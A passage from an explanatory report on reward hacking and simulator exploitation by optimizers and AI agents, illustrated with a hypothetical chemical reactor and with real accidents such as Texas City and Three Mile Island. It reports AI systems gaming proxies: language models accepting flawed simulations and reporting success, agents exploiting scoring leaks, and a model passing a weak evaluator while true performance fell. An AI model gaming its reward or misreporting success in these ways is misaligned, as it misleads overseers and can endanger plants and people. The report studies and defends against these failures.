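- Limits are absolute amounts and not percentages. A stent gets shorter as it expands, and a longer stent shortens by a smaller percentage without being any better. In earlier trials, two of three proposals from prompts that identified the part as a stent had lengthened it.
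- One design beats another only if its score differs by more than 2.5% of the original design's score, roughly the most that the score changes when the same design is rebuilt and simulated again.
- People write the simulation set-up. When language models wrote their own for a simple bar, the weakest accepted simulations that measured the wrong thing, and reported success.

The simulation still contained an artefact, because the three fixed points that stop the virtual stent from sliding put extra load on the bends beside them. A real stent has no such points. In a side experiment, the researchers gave the language model the same numbers without telling it that they described a stent. It moved a connecting link away from one of the fixed points, which brought no gain and made the stent shorten 66% more. When they told it the part was a stent, it proposed wider tips for the narrow bends, which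 reduced the strain.

A conventional optimizer, Tosca, exploited a different gap. Starostina and colleagues ran this industrial program, which reshapes surfaces to reduce stress, on the original stent. It cut its target, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, by 39%. But strain built up in neighbouring regions that the target did not cover, reaching 2.7 times the highest strain in the material data. The simulation held the metal's stress constant beyond the end of those data, so the excess strain did not show up in the calculated stress. They note that an expert might get better results by setting Tosca up differently.

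They also had one of GPT-6 Astra's earlier designs checked in a slower, independent simulation that modeled crimping the stent onto its balloon and damage to the metal, and used a different alloy. The design was 25% less strained than the original in the fast simulation and 14% less in the slow one. The selection effect would produce some drop in the improvement, but the extra steps and the different alloy could also account for it. In the slow simulation, the worst spot carried 63% less damage, but damage passed the critical level in 8.6% of the metal, up from 7.0%, and crimping took about 16% more force. The fast simulation could not show either drawback.

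### High scores without a design

Sometimes the task has an easy answer, so the optimizer doesn't need to exploit an error in the physics. Ding and Do (2026) ran into this repeatedly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *NeutronGym* describes their tasks, in which language models design instruments that guide neutron beams onto a sample, and an established simulator called McStas scores the designs. Before trusting the scores, Ding and Do tried to cheat their own tasks and found nine flaws in the tasks and scoring.

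*No-model probes* test a task with trivial strategies that involve no AI. One probe submits the same design every time. Another copies or calculates an answer from numbers in the task description, and a third reuses the solution to one task on all the others. If a trivial strategy succeeds, an agent's high score on the task proves little, so the probes are also useful before deployment.

Ding and Do rejected four task designs for training:

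| Task | How to pass without designing | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight neutron guide, first version | Beat a target based on a deliberately poor starting design | 80–93% for untrained models |
| Straight neutron guide, repaired | Copy two limits from the task description | 96.3% |
| Scattering instrument | Apply a simple rule to numbers in the description | 56% |
| Curved neutron guide, first version | Let nearly all the neutrons through | About 25% of the tasks |

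Reinforcement learning raised a small language model's success rate on the repaired guide task from 18% to 98.7%, but the copying rule did almost as well. The curved guide passed the test for fixed answers because no single design solved more than 10.7% of the tasks, below the 20% ceiling. Many slightly different designs could each solve the same easy quarter. Ding and Do found this by counting how often the successful designs repeated.

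The scattering task also had a measurement flaw. The instrument needs a plate, called the beamstop, to block neutrons that pass straight through the sample. When a design used the widest possible openings, these neutrons leaked around the beamstop and the detector counted them as signal. One such design scored nearly 12,000 times its target, and 22 of the 35 best designs on file turned out to rely on this leak. An upper limit on the width of the detected pattern didn't rule out these designs, because the leak made the pattern narrower.

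McStas had simulated the leak correctly. Passive optics cannot concentrate neutrons beyond a calculable maximum, so in this task NeutronGym rejects any design that exceeds that maximum by more than 10%. But a leaking beam is physically possible, so Ding and Do had to add a separate check of the geometry.

None of the exploits described here altered the scoring software. Agents with access to code can sometimes tamper with it, which is a security problem that more accurate simulated physics would not solve.

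### Why are there so few cases from plants?

Published examples from simulators of chemical plants, power systems, water networks and buildings are hard to find. The false optima in the simulated vinyl acetate process come close, but the optimizer there exploited models fitted to a simulated plant, not the simulator itself. The shortage is only weak evidence that such exploits are rare. Dharna and colleagues say researchers usually share these stories informally instead of publishing them, and a company that finds a bug in its simulator has little reason to do more than fix it.

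Some evidence suggests that optimizers do not always exploit simulator flaws. In *SCIDESIGNBENCH*, van Dijk and Vrkic (2026) trained a language model against scientific simulators and saw no reward hacking. Its success rates on three kinds of drug-design task, each trained separately, rose from 30% to 41%, from 24% to 36% and from 42% to 59%. The molecules it proposed were chemically valid and resembled real drugs. In NeutronGym, training raised the success rate from 11% to 77% on a repaired task that no fixed design could solve more than 4% of the time, and almost all of the successful designs were different. When Ding and Do simulated those designs again with fresh random numbers, 80% passed all three repeats and 5% failed every time.

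The repaired NeutronGym tasks and most SciDesignBench tasks require a particular value, such as a given drug concentration or beam width, so a prediction that is too high scores no better than one that is too low. An agent that maximizes profit has no such limit, so it gains from every error that overstates profit. These results are therefore weaker evidence about plants than they might seem.

SciDesignBench includes chemical reactors and heat exchangers, but van Dijk and Vrkic used those only to test existing models, not for training. They regard the reward as trustworthy when a simulator solves its equations exactly. An exact solution rules out some numerical errors, such as the one behind the solar slivers, but the equations may still leave something out. Their reactor simulator calculates only steady-state concentrations, so it can't show a temperature climbing out of control.

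The documented flaws suggest what to look for in a twin of the invented reactor. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Type of flaw | Documented case | What it could look like in the reactor's twin |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | Floating solar panels | The cooling valve opens instantly, so the agent waits too long to use it |
| Calculation too coarse | Slivers that cast no shadow | The twin checks the temperature once a minute, and short bursts of feed push it past 180 °C between checks |
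| Wrong physics | Agents riding on boxes | The jacket removes more heat than the cooling water gains |
| Predictions outside the data | Vanishing fireballs | An unfamiliar sequence of settings makes the predicted temperature drop |
| Flat response beyond the data | Strain piling up in the stent | The reaction rate stops rising above 180 °C, so the twin never shows a runaway |
| Fault at a boundary | StarCraft units leaving the control area | A trip ends the run before the twin counts the cost of restarting |

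A solver failure could be just as misleading. If the twin's equations have no stable solution during a thermal runaway, the software might keep returning the last valid temperature, so the agent would see a steady reactor while the temperature was climbing. The stent study's rule that a failed simulation can never win would remove the incentive to exploit such failures.

Ending a simulated run when the plant shuts down can make the shutdown look cheaper than it is. Suppose that recovering from an upset would cost $20,000 in spoiled product, while a trip (an automatic shutdown) ends the run with a penalty of only $5,000. The agent would score $15,000 better by causing a trip. In the real plant the restart might take days, so the simulation should either continue through the restart or include its full cost in the penalty.

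A heat balance is an easy test for some of these faults. At every step, the heat entering the vessel plus the heat released by the reaction must equal the heat leaving plus any heat that builds up inside. A twin in which heat vanishes fails immediately, but one that assumes clean pipes when the real ones have fouled can pass and still overestimate the cooling.

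## How can the objective itself reward unsafe operation?

Even if the reactor's digital twin were perfectly accurate, an agent trained on it could learn to run the real reactor dangerously, because it maximizes whatever its proxy objective rewards.

### When is a proxy safe to maximize?

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that can go wrong in this way. Let J(π) be the total true reward expected from policy π, and J̃(π) the total expected under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

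J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but makes the real outcome worse. For example, under the earlier reactor formula, which penalizes only a trip, π could hold the peak temperature at 180 °C and π′ could hold it at 189 °C.

Their main result is that almost no proxy is free of such pairs. If the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. The only exception is a reward that gives all policies the same score. This is because expected rewards are averages. Suppose the operators value three recipes at 0, 8 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 5 and 10, in the same order. A policy that runs the best recipe on 60% of days and the worst on the rest averages 6 on both measures. It scores higher than the middle recipe under the proxy (6 to 5) but is worth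 less to the operators (6 to 8). Any difference in spacing allows a mixture like this. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help either.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent is limited to a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. An engineer who allows an agent only ten approved recipes could check the proxy against all 45 pairs, provided somebody can judge which recipe in each pair is better.

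The definition is too strict for practical purposes. A single misranked pair of policies makes an objective hackable, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to find them. No hand-written formula matches the operators' preferences exactly, so almost every plant objective is hackable, and the label doesn't distinguish harmless objectives from dangerous ones. The definition also counts cases where the proxy gives an excellent policy a low score, though an agent maximizing the proxy would rarely find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability also doesn't determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

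### What happens when agents get better

Experiments can show how often training finds the bad policies. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments, including traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. It varied the agents' network size, training time, precision of action and quality of observation. Five of the nine proxies produced misaligned behaviour. More capable agents often had higher proxy scores and lower true rewards than weaker ones. In four cases, agents past some level of capability switched abruptly to a different kind of behaviour, and the true reward collapsed.

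In the traffic simulator, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. The agent controlled a few of the cars and stopped them on a motorway slip road. Motorway traffic then moved freely, while the cars on the slip road waited indefinitely.

A more skilled agent can run the reactor less safely. An agent that lets the temperature swing by 10 °C either way has to keep the average below 180 °C to avoid the trip at 190 °C. An agent that can hold the temperature within 1 °C can keep the average just below 189 °C, so it scores higher while staying outside the permitted range all day.

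Pan and colleagues chose their proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real objectives fail. But the pattern has recurred in newer systems. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model trained against a weak evaluator eventually passed it 86% of the time, while its pass rate on a stricter evaluator peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Before the open exploitation began, more and more solutions passed the weak evaluator but only partly met the strict one, so regular independent checks could have given some warning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a rising proxy score with a falling true score as its test for over-optimization, but cautions that this test misses exploits present from the start.

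*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a *base policy*, which in a plant could be the operators' current practice. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In three of Pan and colleagues' environments, the proxies passed the correlation test and still led to hacking. One of them was average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally.

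Their remedy subtracts a penalty that grows as the agent visits situations the base policy rarely reaches. In the traffic simulator, unrestrained optimization raised the true cost to 25 times the base policy's, while the best version of the penalty lowered it to half the base policy's. That result uses the best of several penalty strengths, and finding it requires knowing the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes visits. This restriction matters for a plant because the extra profit may come from situations just outside that range.

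### A penalty cheap enough to pay

An objective can include the right limit but penalize violations too lightly. Building controllers commonly have rewards of this type. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), for example, applies a fixed penalty for each degree outside 20 to 26 °C, which the agent can trade off against energy savings.

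In the reactor, assume that a trip costs so much that the agent never goes above 189 °C. The best-scoring temperature then depends on the charge for exceeding 180 °C:

| Charge for running above 180 °C | Best-scoring peak | Daily score compared with 180 °C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 189 °C | +$9,000 |
| $800 a day per degree | 189 °C | +$1,800 |
| $5,000 a day, however large the excess | 189 °C | +$4,000 |
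| $1,200 a day per degree | 180 °C | 0 |
| $1,200 a day per degree, after the value of each degree rises by half | 189 °C | +$2,700 |

The flat charge discourages an excess of 2 °C but not one of 9 °C, even though the larger excess is more dangerous. In the last row, the penalty is unchanged but the product has become more valuable, so the gain from exceeding the limit is now greater than the penalty.

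The break-even charge, here $1,000 a day per degree, is called the limit's *shadow price*, meaning the profit per degree that the plant gives up by keeping to the limit. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in simulated buildings by running the same controller with the comfort band either as a strict constraint or as a penalty of varying weight. On the 30 training scenarios, weights of 100,000 and 10,000 matched the constraint to within 0.2%. At 3,000, comfort losses rose sixfold while energy and carbon costs fell by 3%. At 1,000, the controller effectively stopped maintaining comfort and cut those costs by 44%.

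A penalty weight of 10,000 worked best on the training scenarios. On 48 unseen buildings, it did 3.9% worse than the constraint overall and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price varies with the building and the climate. On the unseen buildings, a weight of 3,000 multiplied the comfort loss by 76. A penalty tuned for one plant, season or set of prices could fail in the same way when any of these changes.

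The same study found that penalizing violations of a requirement can work better than enforcing it as a constraint when meeting the requirement costs more than it is worth. That approach is reasonable for an office that might get slightly cool, and perhaps for a product that is supposed to be unusually pure, but not for a vessel that can overheat on its own.

### Costs the score leaves out

If the objective omits a cost, the agent is not penalized for incurring it. For example, the reactor's catalyst, the material that speeds up the reaction, wears out faster when it is hot. Suppose a new charge of catalyst costs $7.2 million and lasts 600 days at 170 °C but only 300 days at 180 °C. Running at 180 °C then raises the catalyst cost from $12,000 to $24,000 a day. If the extra ten degrees also add $10,000 a day in production, an agent rewarded only for production gains from the higher temperature,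 while the owner loses $2,000 a day. If catalyst life halves with every ten degrees, the most profitable temperature is about 173 °C. No alarm would sound at 180 °C, since it is within the operating limit.

Corrosion and metal fatigue can turn the same omission into a hazard. For example, a pipe connection that can survive 10,000 cycles of heating and cooling would last 27 years at one cycle a day. An agent that follows electricity prices might earn more by cycling the unit eight times a day, wearing out the connection in under three and a half years. Even if the digital twin predicted every crack perfectly, the agent would have no reason to avoid cracks unless the score included them.

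*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as compression, in which a single score lumps together outcomes that people would regard as very different. Skalse and colleagues show that leaving things out is sometimes harmless. In their example, a robot should clean three rooms of equal value. A reward that covers two of the rooms never ranks a worse result above a better one, but a reward that covers only one ranks cleaning that room above cleaning both of the others. Roughly, the omitted items together must matter less than any single item in the score. The catalyst case fails this test because the omitted $12,000 is more than the $10,000 in the score.

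In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing a proxy that leaves out some of what matters can drive the true value arbitrarily low. Their proof assumes that each further gain in a feature adds less value and requires giving up more of the other features. The loss in a real plant is limited because equipment can only wear out once, but the agent still uses up whatever the objective omits to get more of what it rewards.

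### What happens after the horizon

An optimizer plans over a limited period, its *horizon*, and its objective doesn't count anything that happens afterwards. Hydropower planners have long dealt with this problem. Suppose a reservoir holds enough water to generate 100,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), and the price is $50 per MWh this week but will be $80 in winter. A program that maximizes this week's income will release as much water as the turbines can take. If that empties the reservoir, the water earns $5 million now instead of $8 million in winter.

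To prevent an optimizer from draining the reservoirs by the end of the planning period, hydropower planners give the remaining water a *terminal value*. In *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019), this value is the energy the water could produce multiplied by the average electricity price. Water in the upper of two reservoirs is worth more because it can pass through both power stations on its way down.

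The terminal value has to be about right. At $40 per MWh, the program in the example would still empty the reservoir, and at $90 it would hold water back even from the winter market. *Management strategies for hydropower plants a simple dynamic programming approach* (2023) deliberately values missing water at more than the water could earn, so the best strategy finishes with a full dam. This prevents the strategy from finishing with an empty reservoir, but also from finishing with a partly full one when that would be sensible.

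More detailed methods let the value of stored water vary with conditions. For the hydropower system of Portland General Electric, an American utility, *A Carryover Storage Valuation Framework for Medium-Term Cascaded Hydropower Planning* (2024) uses if-then rules to value stored water based on the energy it could generate in the following period. *Baseline hydropower generation offer curves* (2025) calculates values for New Zealand by reservoir level, week and inflow. In the drier winter weeks, when inflow is lowest, the best policy releases nothing even from a reservoir 80% full.

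The objective can reward delaying maintenance in the same way. Cleaning a fouled cooler might cost $20,000 in lost production today and prevent a $100,000 loss in three months. In a 30-day training episode, only the $20,000 counts, so the agent learns to put off the cleaning, and the reactor gradually loses the cooling it would need in an upset. Charging for wear at the end of each episode would correct this. For the catalyst, the charge for a 30-day run would be $720,000 at 180 °C, which uses a tenth of the catalyst's life, and $360,000 at 170 °C. The extra $360,000 would exceed the $300,000 gained in production at the higher temperature.

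Longer episodes may not be enough, because reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and a step every 15 minutes, a penalty one week away counts at about 0.1% of its full value. A $1 million repair next week would then count about as much as a $1,200 repair today.

### A reading that moves without the temperature

An objective can also depend on a measurement the agent can shift. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, using simulated robots rewarded for running forward. In real legged robots, hard footfalls can overload the motion sensors and make the robot seem faster than it is. They imitated this in a four-legged robot by adding a bonus of ten times its contact force whenever it was moving fast and that force exceeded 400 units. A second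 robot got a bonus when it ran fast with its front end close to the ground, where an optical speed sensor would overestimate its speed.

An ordinary learning algorithm pursued the false rewards. The four-legged robot performed worse on the true measure than one trained without the bonus. Random movements rarely triggered the malfunctions, so a test with random actions would probably have missed them. Because the researchers wrote the faults in by hand and attached large rewards to them, the experiment shows how training responds to such faults but not how common they are.

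They also tested a filter that discards suspect experience. When a reward differs from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, the program trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with the new experience and one without it. It discards the experience if the copy trained on it would do worse by the agent's existing estimate of reward. Agents with this filter performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the simulated robots. The filter needs early data free of exploits, and it can't detect a false reward that the estimate already includes.

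Suppose the reactor's temperature sensor sits beside the feed inlet. A high flow of cold feed could cool the sensor to 179 °C while the hottest part of the vessel is at 187 °C. An objective that penalizes readings above 180 °C would apply no penalty and would credit the agent with $7,000 a day for the extra heat.

This is easy to fix in a simulation. The simulator calculates the true temperature everywhere, so engineers can base the score on that and show the agent only the sensor reading. They can't do this when the agent learns on the real plant, or in a twin fitted to plant records, because the records contain only readings. They can instead add a second measurement that the same trick doesn't affect, such as the heat carried away by the cooling water.

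### Constraints, penalties and priorities

Engineers can make an objective respect the 180 °C limit by charging for crossing it, forbidding it, or ranking it above profit.

The penalty for violating a limit has to stay above the limit's shadow price as conditions change. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty automatically, raising it while violations continue. But Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* that these methods limit the expected total violation, not the violation at each moment. A reactor allowed to exceed its 180 °C limit by an average of 1 °C over a day could spend three hours at 188 °C.

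*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) shows mathematically that sometimes no constant price works. Suppose a furnace can emit 0, 1 or 2 tonnes of a pollutant a day and earns nothing, $8,000 or $20,000 respectively. The owners want to earn as much as possible while emitting at most 1 tonne. If each tonne costs less than $10,000, the best-scoring choice is to emit 2 tonnes, and if it costs more, the best choice is to shut down, so no constant price leads to 1 tonne. Charging more than $12,000 for the second tonne alone would work here.

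A hard constraint prevents the agent from trading a violation for gains elsewhere in the objective. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a rule outside the agent that enforces a ventilation requirement, so the building gets enough fresh air whatever the agent has learned. If the limit is on temperature rather than on an action, the rule needs a model to predict which actions will keep the temperature within the limit.

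The limit can also become impossible to meet. If a cooling pump fails when the vessel is at 179 °C, there may be no setting that keeps it below 180 °C, and an optimizer with a strict constraint then has no valid answer. This can happen even without an emergency. Liebeskind and colleagues' simulated house had no cooling and could start a run too warm, so they had to implement their "hard" limit as a very large penalty. With it, the house had fewer violations but used more energy than with the ordinary penalties.

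An agent may not learn to meet a requirement even when its objective penalizes violations. In the building study by Chen and colleagues, an agent with a fixed penalty never learned to meet the comfort requirement. Another agent's actions passed through a filter that replaced each with the nearest action predicted to keep rooms comfortable. That agent met the requirement from the start but got worse with long training, and an agent with a Lagrangian penalty overtook it.

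An ordered objective minimizes violations first and considers cost only among the options that are equally good on violations. Chen and colleagues use this rule when their constraint can't be met. It also handles the pump failure sensibly, by cutting the feed to keep the overshoot small, whatever the lost production costs. But designers still have to decide how to measure a violation. If the program adds up degrees and hours, ten hours at 181 °C counts the same as one hour at 190 °C, although the second is far more dangerous. A strict order would also sacrifice any amount of production to avoid a hundredth of a degree of overshoot. Designers can add a tolerance to prevent this, but an agent whose reward rises with temperature will use all of it, so a tolerance of half a degree moves the operating point to 180.5 °C.

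All of these methods apply only to requirements that somebody has written down. Laidlaw and colleagues criticize constraints for this reason, arguing that they shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. Showing people what the agent does can reveal missing requirements. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask which runs are better, those by the trained agent or those by a trusted policy, and use the answers to learn a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. On Pan and colleagues' benchmarks, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, but the judges were simulated. An engineer comparing two production charts could miss a thinning pipe wall that the original reward also left out, so the comparison should include equipment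 wear and the state of the plant at the end of the run.

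## Has a real facility been harmed this way?

No investigator seems to have publicly blamed an accident or near miss at an industrial plant on a learning optimizer that exploited its simulation or objective. That holds for well-known accidents and recent news, but a systematic search of incident databases might turn up a case.

The accidents that make the news have the kinds of cause that existed before AI. In June 2025, flammable gas flowed backwards into a furnace at Shell's polymer plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, and exploded, causing $95 million in damage. Federal investigators traced the explosion to the inadvertent opening of valves (gHale, 2026, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*).

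### Few plants and patchy records

The absence of a known case offers little reassurance because few plants have run such agents for many years. Honeywell introduced its control-room platform only in June 2026, and operators who use Evonik's system can ignore a bad recommendation.

A short record without accidents can prove little. Suppose 50 plants have each run an agent for two years without an accident, which makes 100 plant-years. If the true accident rate were 3% per plant-year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no accidents, so the record can't rule out a rate that high. A company might want serious accidents at a unit to happen less than once in 10,000 years. Confirming that from experience alone, with the same confidence, would take about 30,000 plant-years without one.

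The calculation also assumes that every accident and its cause would become public. If only one accident in three were publicly linked to the agent, the same clean record would be compatible with a rate of about 9%.

Incident records are likely to omit the link between a physical event and an agent's decision. "Inadvertent valve opening" describes the event, but doesn't show whether the command came from a person, a conventional controller or an agent. Suppose the agent running the invented reactor picks a recipe whose peak temperature the digital twin underestimates by 10 °C, and the trip at 190 °C stops the feed. The plant's log would show a high-temperature trip, but explaining why the agent chose that recipe would require the version of the policy that was running, the twin it trained on and a record of its decisions. The company and its software vendor hold these, and neither has much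 reason to publish them after a trip that hurt nobody.

Even serious events can go unrecorded. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 led to an investigation by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board. According to its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the same unit's vent stack had been involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, two of them with fires. Three of the eight were not in any database. The investigators had to piece the history together from interviews, logbooks, environmental reports and fire department records, and they received the two most detailed reports months late. None of this involved AI, but an optimizer's odd decision could easily go unrecorded at a refinery that fails to record releases of flammable vapour.

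Gradual damage is even harder to spot. If an agent wore out a catalyst or a pipe connection too quickly, the plant would face a maintenance bill and possibly a leak years later, but no accident that anyone would connect with the agent's objective.

There are no direct cases to study. The nearest evidence comes from three accidents, none involving a learning agent, in which people or conventional automation relied on a measurement that no longer reflected the state of the plant. These are Texas City, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the collapse of the Taum Sauk reservoir in 2005.

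### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The night shift partly filled it and stopped. In the morning there was a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, and the operator at the control board closed the valve that let liquid out of the bottom. The crew then pumped flammable liquid into the tower for about three hours while almost none came out.

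The tower's level gauge covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. It worked by weighing a submerged body, which seems lighter as the liquid rises around it. Once the liquid covers the body, adding more no longer changes the reading, but a change in the liquid's density does. Hot liquid is less dense and supports less of the body's weight, so the gauge shows a lower level. The reading therefore fell as the furnace heated the contents, even though the tower was filling.

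| Time | Gauge reading | Level the reading implied | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 a.m. | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The gauge was working, but nobody had updated its data sheet since 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid. The CSB tested the gauge and calculated that, fully submerged in liquid as hot as the tower's, it would read 78%, the same reading the operators saw.

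Several other safeguards failed. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion, but crews routinely filled the tower past that point during start-ups. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at about 2.4 metres but never did, probably because its parts were worn and misaligned. The board operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. The glass tube for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for years. The tower had no automatic shutoff to stop the feed at a high level. Technicians had begun testing the critical alarms the day before, but a supervisor told them there was no time to finish.

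The flows in and out of the tower would have shown the danger, but they appeared on different screens, and the control system didn't compare them. About 20,000 barrels a day were going in and nothing was coming out, which raises the level in a tower of that width by nearly 12 metres an hour. The level was 4 metres when the feed resumed at 9:51, so it would have reached roughly 20 metres by 11:16, which matches the CSB's later calculation.

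At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top into the overhead pipe, and its weight forced open three relief valves, which sent it to a drum and vent stack of a 1950s design with no flare to burn off what came out. Liquid shot from the stack and evaporated, and the vapor exploded six minutes after the valves opened, most likely ignited by an idling truck. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers, and injured 180. Financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

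The same error could mislead an optimizer, because the gauge became more reassuring as the tower became more dangerous. Anyone relying on the gauge would have thought the situation was improving, and an agent that lost points for a rising reading would have had no reason to intervene.

But a much simpler machine, an ordinary automatic controller, might have prevented the accident. The start-up procedure called for automatic control with a set point of 50%. The false reading never fell below 78% before the tower overflowed, so the controller would probably have kept the outlet open. The operators had switched to manual because they knew from experience that the level tended to swing, and they worried that a low level could cut the flow to the furnace and halt the start-up. In 15 of 19 start-ups over five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. The board operator believed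 the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within that range.

This resembles optimizing a flawed objective. The crew could see the downside of interrupting the start-up, and they could satisfy a limit on the screen without satisfying it in the tower. But they were following a habit that usually worked, not searching for settings that made the gauge read wrong, and they didn't know that it could read low when the tower was full.

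BP's management provides a closer parallel because people were optimizing a proxy objective. The company took its low rate of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts, as a sign that the refinery was safe, and its goals and rewards focused on such figures. The CSB concluded that the injury rate was a misleading indicator of the risk of fires and explosions.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The best-known misleading indicator in a control room was a small light at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident there. Most later accounts are based on its October 1979 report.

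At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped. Without that water, the steam generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, and the pressure in its cooling system rose. A relief valve opened and the reactor shut down within seconds, both as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

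The valve's light on the control panel went out. The light was wired to the electrical supply that opened the valve, so its going out showed only that the control system had cut the power to make the valve close. No instrument directly measured the valve's position. The operators concluded that the valve had closed, but it stayed open for more than two hours, until someone shut a second valve in the same line.

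The pipe leading away from the valve was also unusually hot, as it would be if steam were flowing through it. But one of the valves there had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to high temperatures in that pipe and attributed the reading to the leak.

A second measurement, the water level in the pressurizer, did at least as much harm as the light. The pressurizer is a tank connected to the reactor that keeps the pressure steady, and the operators used its level to judge how much water was in the whole system. Normally, a high level means there is plenty of water everywhere. But the stuck valve was on top of the tank. As the pressure dropped, steam formed elsewhere in the system and pushed water towards the opening, so the pressurizer filled up while the reactor was losing water. Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators'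 training had stressed never letting the tank fill completely, so they cut the pumps back within a few minutes.

The water level eventually fell below the top of the reactor core, which overheated. About half the core melted, although nobody knew this until engineers could look inside years later. Unit 2 never ran again, but the containment building held, and too little radiation escaped to have a detectable effect on health.

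A digital twin has the same flaw as the indicator light at Three Mile Island if it records a valve's commanded position as its actual position. A stuck valve then can't occur in training, so the agent has no chance to learn that a hot pipe might mean one. This is an ordinary omission that engineers can correct once they think of it. But at Three Mile Island the valve failed at random, and nobody had chosen an action to benefit from how the light would respond.

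The pressurizer is the better comparison. Its level was a good proxy for the amount of water in the system while the plant ran normally, and people had learned to trust it under those conditions. When the plant entered an unfamiliar state, the two moved in opposite directions, and the operators acted to bring the level back to normal at the expense of the actual amount of water. An agent rewarded for keeping the level within its normal band could have made the same choice. Like the operators, it would have caused harm by reacting to an upset, without having sought one out.

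The same kind of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also reduced the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and there was no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send new instructions to its customers, but the warning had not reached the crew at Three Mile Island 18 months later. Plants that share a vendor's agent today could also fail to learn of each other's near misses if the vendor does not pass on the warnings.

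### Taum Sauk, 2005

The failure at Taum Sauk, a pumped-storage station in Missouri, comes closest to the kind an optimizer might cause, because the plant's own operation moved the sensors. The station pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir when electricity is cheap and lets it run back down through turbines when electricity is expensive. No river feeds the upper reservoir, and in 2005 it had no spillway to carry off excess water, so water would go over the top if the pumps ran too long.

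In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, replaced the instruments and lined the reservoir to stop it leaking. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), the report of an independent panel of engineers, explains that the new sensors sat in plastic pipes running down the inside of the reservoir. To avoid piercing the new liner, the designers did not bolt the pipes firmly to the concrete. The sensors measured water pressure, from which the control system calculated the depth. If a pipe bent and lifted its sensor by a metre, the calculated water level would be a metre too low.

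The operators also began filling the reservoir higher. *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, found that the plant had historically kept the water at least 60 centimetres below the lowest point of the wall. After the new liner went in, AmerenUE reduced that margin to about 30 centimetres, and sensor errors may have reduced it to 8 centimetres.

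Warnings followed in the autumn of 2005. On 25 September, winds from the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall. Two days later, staff climbed onto a vehicle to look and found the water much closer to the top of the wall than the instruments indicated, so they added a correction of about 12 centimetres to the reading. In early October they found that the pipes had come loose. They lowered the pumps' shut-off level by another 60 centimetres, to about 90 centimetres below the lowest part of the wall, and kept running the plant.

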